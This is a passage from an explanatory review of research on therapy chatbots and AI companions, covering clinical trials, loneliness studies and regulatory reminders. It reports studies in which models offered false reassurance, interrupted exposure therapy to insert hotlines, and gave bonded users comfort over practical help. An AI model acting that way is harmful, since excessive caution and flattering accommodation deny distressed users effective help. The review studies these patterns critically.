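Marketing can add to the confusion. According to Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, the website of the mental health chatbot Woebot said in 2023 that American regulators had not evaluated the chatbot and that it should not replace clinical care. The website also said that traditional care "is not always there when it's needed".

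It is unclear how many users have this misconception. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* reports that some students believed AI could offer therapy like a professional's. But only two of the 32 general theoretical papers collected in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mention the problem.

### Design, competence and responsibility

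A user can misjudge what a chatbot's maker built and tested it for, what it can do well, or which uses anyone will take responsibility for. These limits don't always coincide. ChatGPT can explain a breathing exercise well, even though OpenAI built it for many tasks and not as a therapist. A mental health chatbot that has done well in a trial with depressed adults may be useless to someone with psychosis.

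Of a chatbot's limits, users may most easily forget that it cannot take responsibility for them. If a patient misses her appointment after a bad week, her therapist can ring her, and can call an ambulance if she seems to be in danger. A licensing board can discipline a therapist who neglects a patient. A chatbot can display a hotline number, but the user has to make the call, and if she closes the app, nothing more happens unless the company has arranged for a person to step in. A more intelligent model wouldn't change this, but a differently designed service could. Jane's chatbot, for example, alerted her therapist, who then intervened.

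Even researchers often have no procedure for detecting acute risks such as self-harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found such a procedure in only 18% of studies with clients.

### What trials of therapy chatbots have found

The best-known trial did have such a procedure. It tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019 with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, of whom 106 were randomly assigned to Therabot and the rest to a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could continue without prompts for another four.

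According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved more than people on the waiting list. But the percentages compare users with their own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because the people on it get no attention and know they are missing out.

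Therabot also relied on staff, who monitored its conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in total, so staff had to act about once in every thousand messages. With 106 users, the 15 safety interventions mean that up to one user in seven needed help from staff during the trial. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. The trial tested software and staff together, so anyone who takes its results as evidence for an unsupervised app is making the same mistake as Jane.

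In a larger 2025 trial, described in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of an AI chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by about 2.2 points more than either of the other groups. On a 27-point depression scale, it improved by 2 points more than the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. The trial doesn't show that a chatbot can outperform good therapy, because the group therapy apparently reduced anxiety no more than waiting did.

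Average results can also hide the people a chatbot doesn't help. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults using a model trained for mental health. The study had no control group, and Slingshot AI, which develops such models, took part in it. On average, depression and anxiety fell considerably within ten weeks, but the researchers classified 57% of the users as not responding.

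Analyses that pool many trials find smaller benefits. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes an analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative AI. Depression improved by 0.21 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without, which would put the average chatbot user ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. Under a stricter statistical method, that benefit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anxiety did not clearly improve. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias, and few followed people beyond three months.

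Trials disagree partly because they compare chatbots with different things. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, students who used chatbots improved in both depression and anxiety by about 0.4 standard deviations more than students who got little or nothing. In two trials where the comparison group also had a conversation partner, the chatbot had no reliable advantage.

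A therapy chatbot may have no advantage over a general assistant, at least for people with mild problems. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) had 147 adults use ChatMind, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), or neither for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved by a little under half a standard deviation more than the group that used neither. The two chatbots did not differ clearly on any measure, although the trial was too small to rule out a useful difference. A larger share of people completed all their sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%).

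This result supports distinguishing what a chatbot was built for from what it can do, but it doesn't support relying on ChatGPT in a crisis. The researchers excluded people in psychiatric treatment and recorded no safety incidents, so neither chatbot had to handle an emergency. ChatMind would have redirected users who mentioned self-harm to a helpline, while the researchers relied on OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT.

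### Replies to vulnerable users

Comparing a chatbot's comforting reply with a therapist's can show what the chatbot's may lack. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave the same two scripts to 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots, including GPT-4, Pi and Replika. One script was about a relationship problem involving both partners' parents, and the other was about a person with depression and social anxiety who eventually mentioned suicidal thoughts. The researchers counted what each therapist and chatbot did in response.

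| Average number of times | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the person to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explained something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the person did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the person | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots also wrote more than three times as many words as the therapists. Therapists ask questions partly because the same complaint can have very different causes. A man who says he can't sleep may be grieving, drinking too much coffee or entering a manic episode, and advice that helps with one of these can be useless for another. Scholich and colleagues concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unsafe for mental health conversations, particularly in a crisis.

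The May 2024 tests used chatbot models that companies have since replaced several times. The scripts were also fixed, so the imaginary person never answered any questions. A more recent comparison used live sessions, which researchers scored on a scale for human therapists. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the AI showed a great deal of empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

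Neither study shows what happens when a user returns week after week. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, examined about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They used a language model to label each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed, such as distress or a request for help, and each reply by what it did. From these labels they estimated how likely each chatbot was to answer a given kind of message in ways such as giving advice, asking a question or agreeing. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would best explain a system's behavior. It describes how a chatbot tends to reply, but doesn't reveal what its developer rewarded.

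When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was much more likely than Replika or Character.AI to give advice. Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the researchers had to pool 112 different characters.

In the GPT-4.1 conversations, 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a version that remembered earlier sessions. When they expressed inner distress, the probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points from the first week to the last. The share of replies that set a boundary, disagreed or referred the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week, but very few of these replies challenged anything the user had said.

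Some of this decline may be harmless, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has less to ask. But a user who was only tired in the first week may be desperate by the fourth. Chu and colleagues didn't judge whether individual replies were appropriate, and OpenAI has released several models since GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025.

They also compared groups of users, but treat the results as exploratory because some groups were very small. When an outside event had upset users, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of those with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness than of others. Replika asked such people more questions about inner distress and agreed with their beliefs less often, so chatbots don't necessarily ask fewer questions of the people who are worst off.

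Neacșu (2026), in *AI in Psychotherapy*, cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 redirected users to help more often than its predecessor and flattered them less, but the scoping review mentions early independent analyses that still found risks.

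### Comfort that keeps a worry going

A comforting reply can be unhelpful even when everything in it is true. Suppose the nurse comes home wondering whether she gave a patient the right dose. She remembers checking the label, and the chart was in order. She tells ChatGPT this, and it replies that she followed the procedure and that the patient is almost certainly fine. She relaxes for twenty minutes, then wonders whether she read the label properly and asks again.

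Therapists call this reassurance-seeking, and it is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety. The relief brings her back, as it does after a bad shift, but here it also keeps the problem going, because she learns that she needs an answer before she can rest. So therapists often help people who do this to tolerate the doubt, and ask their families to stop reassuring them. ChatGPT will answer as often as she asks. A warning about its limits wouldn't stop her, because she already knows that it has never seen the patient.

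Suhas and colleagues tested how models respond when comforting a patient interferes with treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients recount a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the fear until it weakens. If the therapist keeps soothing them, they don't learn that they can bear the fear. The researchers gave four models 250 scenarios from this therapy, and a panel of three language models scored the replies from 0 to 1. All four models scored above 0.9 for acknowledging what the patient had said. In the most severe scenarios, three of them scored between 0.22 and 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They interrupted the exercise to calm the patient, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis hotlines.

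Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards models for being agreeable and cautious. This is somewhat unfair, because although the interruptions are mistakes if a qualified therapist is supervising the exercise, stopping may be the better choice for someone reliving an assault alone at home. A general assistant usually can't tell which situation it is in. But the results show that a model can acknowledge distress almost perfectly and still be bad at treating it.

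It is harder to establish that chatbots keep people anxious in everyday use. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.4 standard deviations but had almost no effect on anxiety. Reassurance could explain the difference, since it soothes worry without resolving it. But the Israeli students' anxiety did fall, so chatbots don't always keep people anxious. The effect may depend largely on whether a chatbot teaches people to handle their worries or only reassures them.

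A year-long American trial found a possible sign of the problem. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes how researchers gave 400 people from ethnic minorities, all pregnant or caring for a young baby, either a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's books. Anxiety and depression ended up about the same in both groups. People who used the chatbot more were more anxious. The chatbot may have increased their anxiety, or anxious people may have had more questions to ask it.

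### What a bond adds

Misjudging what a chatbot can do might be more dangerous for users who have bonded with it, because the bond could lead them to bring it harder problems, discount warnings, or put off seeing a professional. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

In the British trial, people who discussed their own lives with the chatbot became steadily more comfortable confiding in it than those who debated policy with it. Therabot's users often started conversations themselves and used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the Therabot trial's senior researcher, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Neither trial tested whether attachment leads people to bring more dangerous problems to a chatbot.

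Confiding in a chatbot isn't bad in itself. In the Israeli trial, students who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more and improved more. When a Therabot user disclosed suicidal thoughts, a member of staff could join the conversation, but the same disclosure to an unsupervised app may reach nobody.

Chatbots may also reply differently to attached users. In exploratory comparisons by Chu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 expressed more care and gave less advice when strongly bonded users asked for help. These users would have more reason to feel cared for while getting less practical help. Replika, by contrast, gave its bonded users more advice when something had upset them.

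Evidence that attached users discount warnings is weaker. Spanish users with higher dependency scores trusted their chatbots more, but many of the dependent users whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed were openly sceptical of theirs. Some users who appear to ignore a warning cannot act on it, like the woman who told her Character.AI persona that she couldn't afford a therapist. Chu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study which found that replies with many referrals reduced people's motivation to seek help. A hotline number may feel like a rejection to someone who has just confided in a chatbot she is fond of.

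The claim that chatbots delay professional care rests mostly on opinion. Neacșu warns that overconfidence in these tools "could delay necessary professional intervention", and the paper on students' perceptions draws the same inference from students' beliefs. Neither tracked when people sought help. To test the claim, a researcher would have to compare people with similar symptoms, some attached to a chatbot and some not, and record how long each took to see a professional. The researcher would also need to know whether they had gone without care before they started using the chatbot. Some participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study had given up therapy because of its cost, so the chatbot had not kept them from it. Almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment at the time.

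After a year in the maternal health trial, people with the chatbot did not differ significantly from those with the books in postpartum checkups or emergency visits. This is evidence against the idea that having a health chatbot keeps people away from doctors. But a postpartum checkup is routine and takes less resolve than asking for psychiatric help, and the trial tested access to a chatbot rather than attachment to one.

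A chatbot most plausibly delays someone from getting care when it comforts them without treating their condition. More than half the users in the pilot by Hull and colleagues did not respond to treatment, but some of them may still have felt better after each conversation. That relief could keep them coming back, and they may not notice that they are as depressed as they were months earlier.

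## Does dependency cause loneliness or follow from it?

By spring, the nurse talks to ChatGPT every morning, speaks to her sister less than she used to, and feels lonelier than she did in January. At least three explanations fit these facts, so the chatbot may not be the cause.

According to the displacement hypothesis, chatbot use isolates people. A woman who works nights has limited time and patience for conversation after a shift, and once the chatbot has comforted her, she has less reason to ring her sister. According to the compensation hypothesis, as in the unmet-need argument, she uses the chatbot because night work has already cut her off from people and left her lonely. Loneliness and chatbot use may also reinforce each other, so that she opens the app because she is lonely, using it keeps her from people, and she opens it sooner the next day.

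Researchers also consider the more hopeful stimulation hypothesis, that talking to a chatbot makes people more sociable. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, and they were more likely to go through with it than people who had talked to the AI about something irrelevant.

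Displacement, compensation and a loop between the two all predict that people who use chatbots for company will be lonelier, so a one-day survey can't show which is happening. To test displacement, researchers can give a chatbot to some people at random and not to others, and compare the groups later. To test compensation, they would have to relieve some people's loneliness, say by introducing them to possible friends, and see whether those people turn to chatbots less. None of the main studies has done this. The next best method is to survey the same people repeatedly and check whether loneliness or chatbot use rises first.

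Most of these studies measure how much people use a chatbot or whether they use it for company, not whether they can do without it, so they provide only indirect evidence about dependency.

### Relief from being heard

Replika's chief executive and investors told business researchers that people used the app because they were lonely, and that it helped. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested both claims in six studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They first trained language models to detect loneliness in real conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and in reviews of companion apps, and found that some users brought it up without prompting.

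In one experiment, a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. Participants had expected less relief from the chatbot than they got, which may help explain why someone who first opens a chatbot for help with a letter later returns for comfort.

Another experiment compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler program that could do only basic tasks. The companion's advantage came partly from keeping up a conversation better, but making people feel heard seemed to matter more. This is evidence that feeling understood relieves loneliness, at least for the moment. The longest of these experiments lasted a week, and none tested whether people later saw more or less of their friends.

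*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. The survey took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. On a standard questionnaire, 90% of the students were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Earlier research had found that 53% of American students were lonely. Yet 90% of the Replika users also felt they had medium to high social support.

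Thirty of the students (3%) wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the rest, 23% said Replika stimulated their contact with other people, 8% said it displaced that contact, and 69% reported neither.

These students volunteered their claims, and if even a few of the thirty were right, Replika was very valuable to them. But nobody can say what would have happened to them without it. The sample also included only people who had stayed with the app, so it missed anyone who had quit in the first month because it made them feel worse. People may also misjudge whether the app has displaced their friendships, because friendships often fade too slowly for anyone to notice a cause. And although the students were unusually lonely, Maples and colleagues could not tell whether loneliness had drawn them to Replika.

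### When researchers decide who gets a chatbot

A longer trial at the University of British Columbia, reported in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot named Sam every day for two weeks, to text another student, or to write a one-sentence journal entry. Li and her colleagues designed Sam to listen actively, validate feelings and express care without judging. They thought it might help as much as a fellow student (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

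Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted the chatbot Sam were about as lonely afterward as those who kept a journal, even though Sam's messages showed more empathy and engagement than the students' did. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that both kinds of texting eased bad moods right away, but texting Sam didn't lead to a feeling of belonging.

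Li's team suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students showed the chatbot Sam far less empathy than they showed each other. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. By the end, a third of the students in the human group had swapped contact details, but very few of Sam's partners kept texting it.

Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so Sam had little loneliness to relieve. That can't be the whole explanation, because the students who texted each other started with similar levels of loneliness and improved. It may have helped that they had met briefly beforehand.

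These results are compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues, who measured loneliness soon after each conversation. A chatbot can make someone feel less alone right after a conversation without making them less lonely a month later. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on Li's trial, compares chatbots to potato chips and told the Association for Psychological Science, "If you're starving and what you have available is some chips, eat them".

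Sam didn't make students lonelier than the journal did, so the trial doesn't support displacement either. In the British trial, a month with a warm chatbot rather than a cold one made no meaningful difference to social health. Guingrich and Graziano found that three weeks of Replika had no overall effect on people's loneliness or relationships compared with word games. People in their study who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends. But the researchers didn't assign how humanlike people found Replika, so the study can't show that this perception caused the larger effects.

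OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial most often cited as evidence of harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a kind of chatbot, such as text or voice, and a kind of conversation. Neither had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results, including greater dependence, whichever version they had.

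The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but let each person decide how much to use it beyond the daily task, so the trial doesn't prove that heavy use makes people dependent and lonely. A woman whose boyfriend leaves her in the second week may talk to the chatbot for hours and feel lonelier, but the breakup would have made her lonelier even without the chatbot. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also can't show whether they would have been better off with none.

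There is some experimental evidence on the other side. A 2026 study reported that people who gave up AI for a while became less lonely and socialized more. But they gave up all AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of AI companionship.

Two further experiments, described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026), asked students to imagine using a chatbot. In the first, 167 students read about either an empathetic chatbot or a robotic one. Those who read about the empathetic one gave answers that suggested better personal wellbeing but less interest in seeing people. The second, with 350 students, found a stronger effect when they pictured the chatbot sitting in their room. The students were only predicting their own behavior. The researchers also collected comments from Replika users, one of whom wrote, "I am hardly left with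 any time to talk to my friends". So some people do report that chatbot use displaces time with friends, even if this doesn't show up in the averages of a short trial.

### Which rises first

Displacement might take longer than a month, since a friend whose calls go unanswered usually keeps trying for a while. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 26% to 30% of them used chatbots socially at any one time. This included asking for advice on life decisions as well as looking for company.

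Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and tested both directions each time.

| | Does loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Does chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| **One question about emotional isolation** | Yes | Yes |
| **Broader measure of social connection** | Yes | No clear effect |

The results supported compensation on both measures, but supported displacement only on the single question about isolation. Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. That is reasonable, but a broader questionnaire is also usually more reliable than a single question, because one careless answer matters less, so the lack of support there is a reason to doubt displacement. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory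 and urge caution.

Even if chatbot use rises before loneliness does, something else may have caused both. Someone who falls ill might start chatting to an AI in her first week at home and become lonely only after three months, when her friends stop visiting. Folk and Dunn asked about several major events, such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent, but they could not ask about every event that might have this effect. They found that people felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, which is hard to square with the idea that people use chatbots to make up for missing connection. Perhaps too few people broke up for the surveys to detect an effect, or people sought comfort from chatbots for a few weeks and had stopped by the next survey.

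People were also talking less before chatbots could have been responsible. The Association for Psychological Science reports that, in an analysis of audio recordings from over 2,000 people, the number of words spoken per day fell by about 28% between 2005 and 2019. Although people may now be talking less and using chatbots more, the first trend is much older.

### What Character.AI users say and do

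If people seek comfort from chatbots without describing it that way, surveys of "companionship" will misclassify many of them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, could compare what people said with what they did. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analyzed 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of them.

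Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. In the donated chats, users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions and engaged in romantic or intimate roleplay in 68%.

This gap could exist even if users answered honestly and understood their own motives. The survey let them choose only one main reason, and a man who comes for entertainment may still mention his divorce. Much of Character.AI consists of stories, and a user who writes a scene in which a wounded knight begs for comfort may not need any himself. Language models also did the sorting, and they may have made mistakes. Still, many people evidently get emotional support from a product without considering it their main reason for using it.

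Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing, whichever way the researchers identified it. They measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 points lower than others who used them equally intensively, and people who described a companion in their own words scored 0.32 points lower. Intensive use itself was associated with higher wellbeing in both comparisons, but not in the analysis of donated chats.

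The link between using chatbots for companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger among people who used them intensively or confided in them a lot, but only when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason for using chatbots. The most confiding conversations were often about emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18%). Confiding in other people usually goes with greater wellbeing, so Zhang and colleagues see the chatbot finding as a possible warning. A simpler explanation is that distressed people have more distress to confide. The researchers surveyed each person only once, and they acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

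Some of the publicity was less careful. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) states that intense use among people with small social networks went with poor wellbeing. In the paper, people with small networks had lower wellbeing overall, but more intense use went with higher wellbeing. For someone with an average network, one standard deviation of extra intensity went with about 0.25 points higher wellbeing. This figure shrank by 0.11 points for each additional standard deviation of network size, so it was about 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. Intensive users with few friends were therefore doing better than light users with few friends. This doesn't prove that chatbots helped them, but it gives little support to the idea of a vicious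 circle.

### The same platform a year later

*Living with AI Companions*, by largely the same team, gives better evidence on the order of events. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

Chatbot use showed signs of reinforcing itself. People who used chatbots more intensively in the first survey tended to use them more intensively in the second. They also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves, even after adjusting for how much they had done so at the start. Those who had used chatbots for companionship at the start later used them more intensively. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. However, confiding more at the start did not predict more intensive use later, which counts somewhat against the idea that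 disclosure draws people in.

Early chatbot use was only weakly associated with wellbeing a year later. The association was indirect: early users tended to remain users, and people who were using chatbots heavily at the second survey were slightly worse off. For intensity of use, the indirect association was −0.03. If one person's use was a standard deviation more intensive than another's at the start, the model predicts that her wellbeing would be 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route, or about a twentieth of a point on a typical seven-point question from the survey. That difference would be too small to notice in any one person, though a small average could hide a few people who got much worse.

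The case for displacement rests on a mediation analysis, which splits the association between two things into a part that runs through a third thing and a part that doesn't. Here the third thing was time spent with other people in person. The calculation for intensity has two steps:

- People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others.
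- People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher.

Time with others accounts for about −0.02 of the association (−0.17 × 0.14), leaving −0.06. In-person contact therefore explains only about a quarter of the total. The paper nevertheless concludes that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbots and wellbeing, apparently because the −0.06 was not statistically significant.

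Mediation also can't prove cause in this study, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing. A man whose two closest friends move abroad might see fewer people, become unhappy and start spending his evenings on Character.AI. His answers would fit the displacement model even though the chatbot didn't cause him to see fewer people. To show displacement, the researchers would have needed to measure participants' time with other people at the start and find that it fell after their chatbot use rose.

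The other difficulty is that only 37% of the original participants came back for the follow-up survey. Most of the others had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, which is less worrying than if they had refused to answer. But the people who returned had been less intensive users at the start and had lower wellbeing, so the study lost many of the heavy users who were most important to follow. The study would underestimate the harm if heavy users who became isolated were especially likely to drop out, and overestimate it if those who dropped out had happily moved on.

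The researchers used a standard correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return, given their first answers, and adjusts the results. It can account for heavy users returning less often, but it can't recover what happened to a participant after her last survey if nothing she said at the start distinguished her from those who stayed. Folk and Dunn faced a milder form of the problem, since fewer than half of their participants completed all four surveys.

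### People with few friends

The compensation theory predicts that people with few friends will seek company from chatbots. On Character.AI, they did so slightly more than others, and they also confided more. Network size, age, sex, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who came mainly for companionship, so having few friends is a poor predictor of this use. Single people were, if anything, slightly less likely than people with partners to come mainly for companionship.

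If chatbots made up for missing friends, companionship should look more beneficial, or at least less harmful, for isolated users than for those with many friends. Zhang and colleagues found instead that companionship was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same degree whether people had many close contacts or few, and further statistical tests supported the absence of a meaningful difference. Companionship apparently neither offset the disadvantage of having few friends nor increased it.

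### Older adults

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) found nearly the reverse in a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, southern China. Most previous studies had looked at younger people. Of those surveyed, 168 had used AI in the past three months for company, for reassurance or to share their feelings. Loneliness was scored from 3 to 9, and the researchers adjusted for education, health, bereavement, living alone, confidence with smartphones and other factors.

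AI users were less lonely than non-users. The difference was 1.6 points among people with relatively few ties to family and friends and 0.7 points among people with relatively many. This pattern is consistent with chatbots compensating well for missing company. An older man who has outlived his friends may also have less human contact for a chatbot to displace than a student does.

Dependence, by contrast, was associated with more loneliness. The researchers measured dependence by asking AI users whether they felt unsettled when the app was unavailable, found it hard to stop using it, and needed it to calm down or manage their emotions. Each extra point on this five-point scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often and had similar social networks. A user who scored 4 on dependence would be about 1.5 points lonelier than a similar user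 who scored 2, which is nearly as large as the difference between users and non-users among people with few social ties.

These two results are compatible. Most people who chat with an AI for company may benefit from it, while the users who depend on it are the loneliest. But the survey can't show which came first. Lonelier people may come to depend on the chatbot, dependence may make them lonelier, or people it failed to comfort may have stopped using it and been counted as non-users, which would make the remaining users look better off. The researchers also recruited people through health centers and community activities, so they would have missed the most isolated residents, who don't go to either.

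### Five kinds of user

Averages can also be misleading when users differ in more ways than age or number of friends. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, November 2026) reanalyzed data from 467 American and British adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with a general assistant. The study used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. The questions covered how useful people found the AI, how much they felt they grew through it, how connected they felt to it, how far they saw it as part of themselves, and whether they thought it could feel.

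Five groups emerged. The table gives simpler descriptions of them, with average scores on seven-point scales.

| Group | Share of users | Need for closeness met | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Close but more casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Treat it as an object | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |

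People's group explained 34% of the variation in how far their need for closeness was met, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The first figure partly reflects an overlap between questions, because the closeness questions asked how interacting with the AI affected people's feelings of connection. The loneliness questions asked about their lives in general, where the bond made much less difference.

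The most strongly bonded users were the least lonely, the opposite of what a simple version of displacement predicts. They also found the AI most useful. But this group contained only about 30 people and was clearly less lonely than only two of the other four groups. In Guangzhou, the lonelier users were those who struggled without the chatbot, and Sahandi and Banks didn't sort users by whether they could stop. Weekly hours of use had no clear association with loneliness once the researchers took the groups into account.

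This evidence doesn't establish how chatbots affect people who are severely lonely. Li's controlled trial included few very lonely students, and the Replika survey, which included hundreds, had no control group. Dunn considers the question urgent because companies may offer chatbots to such people with good intentions but isolate them further.

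## What has been tried to prevent or reduce dependency

Companies and lawmakers began trying to reduce dependency before researchers had agreed on its cause, so each remedy is based on a guess about why people become dependent. Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine should help if they believe it is something more. Retraining the model to be less warm and agreeable should help if those traits keep people coming back, and a gentler way to stop using it should help if they have formed a bond with it. If people depend on a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to when they need to, hardly anything that companies or lawmakers have adopted would give them someone.

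### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A New York law requires companion chatbots to display a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not a person. The reminder also states that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human*). Lawmakers expect people who keep this in mind to rely on the chatbot less.

Some evidence supports this. People felt less connected to the writer of a reply when experimenters told them it was an AI, and the New York message is aimed at the same impression that somebody cares. A month with a warm chatbot also slightly strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious, which a reminder might correct.

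Laestadius and Campos-Castillo object in a February 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders mostly repeat what users have known for months, whereas readers learn something new from a label on a stranger's reply. Campos-Castillo told Higley that there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments.

They also think reminders could make dependency worse, because a user who is reminded that nobody is there to judge her may confide more and so grow closer to the chatbot. This is somewhat at odds with their first objection. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. At most, it might reassure someone who is hesitating to share something embarrassing.

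Their other worry, that reminders will hurt people, is more convincing. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users draw comfort from a companion but are sad that it is artificial. One woman in the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues read felt this sadness without any reminder.

In the gravest case they describe, a user might want to die to join the chatbot. According to UW-Milwaukee, a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots and had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both. These deaths are a reason to be careful about what a reminder says about the companion's "reality",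 but they don't show that a reminder has ever provoked such a wish.

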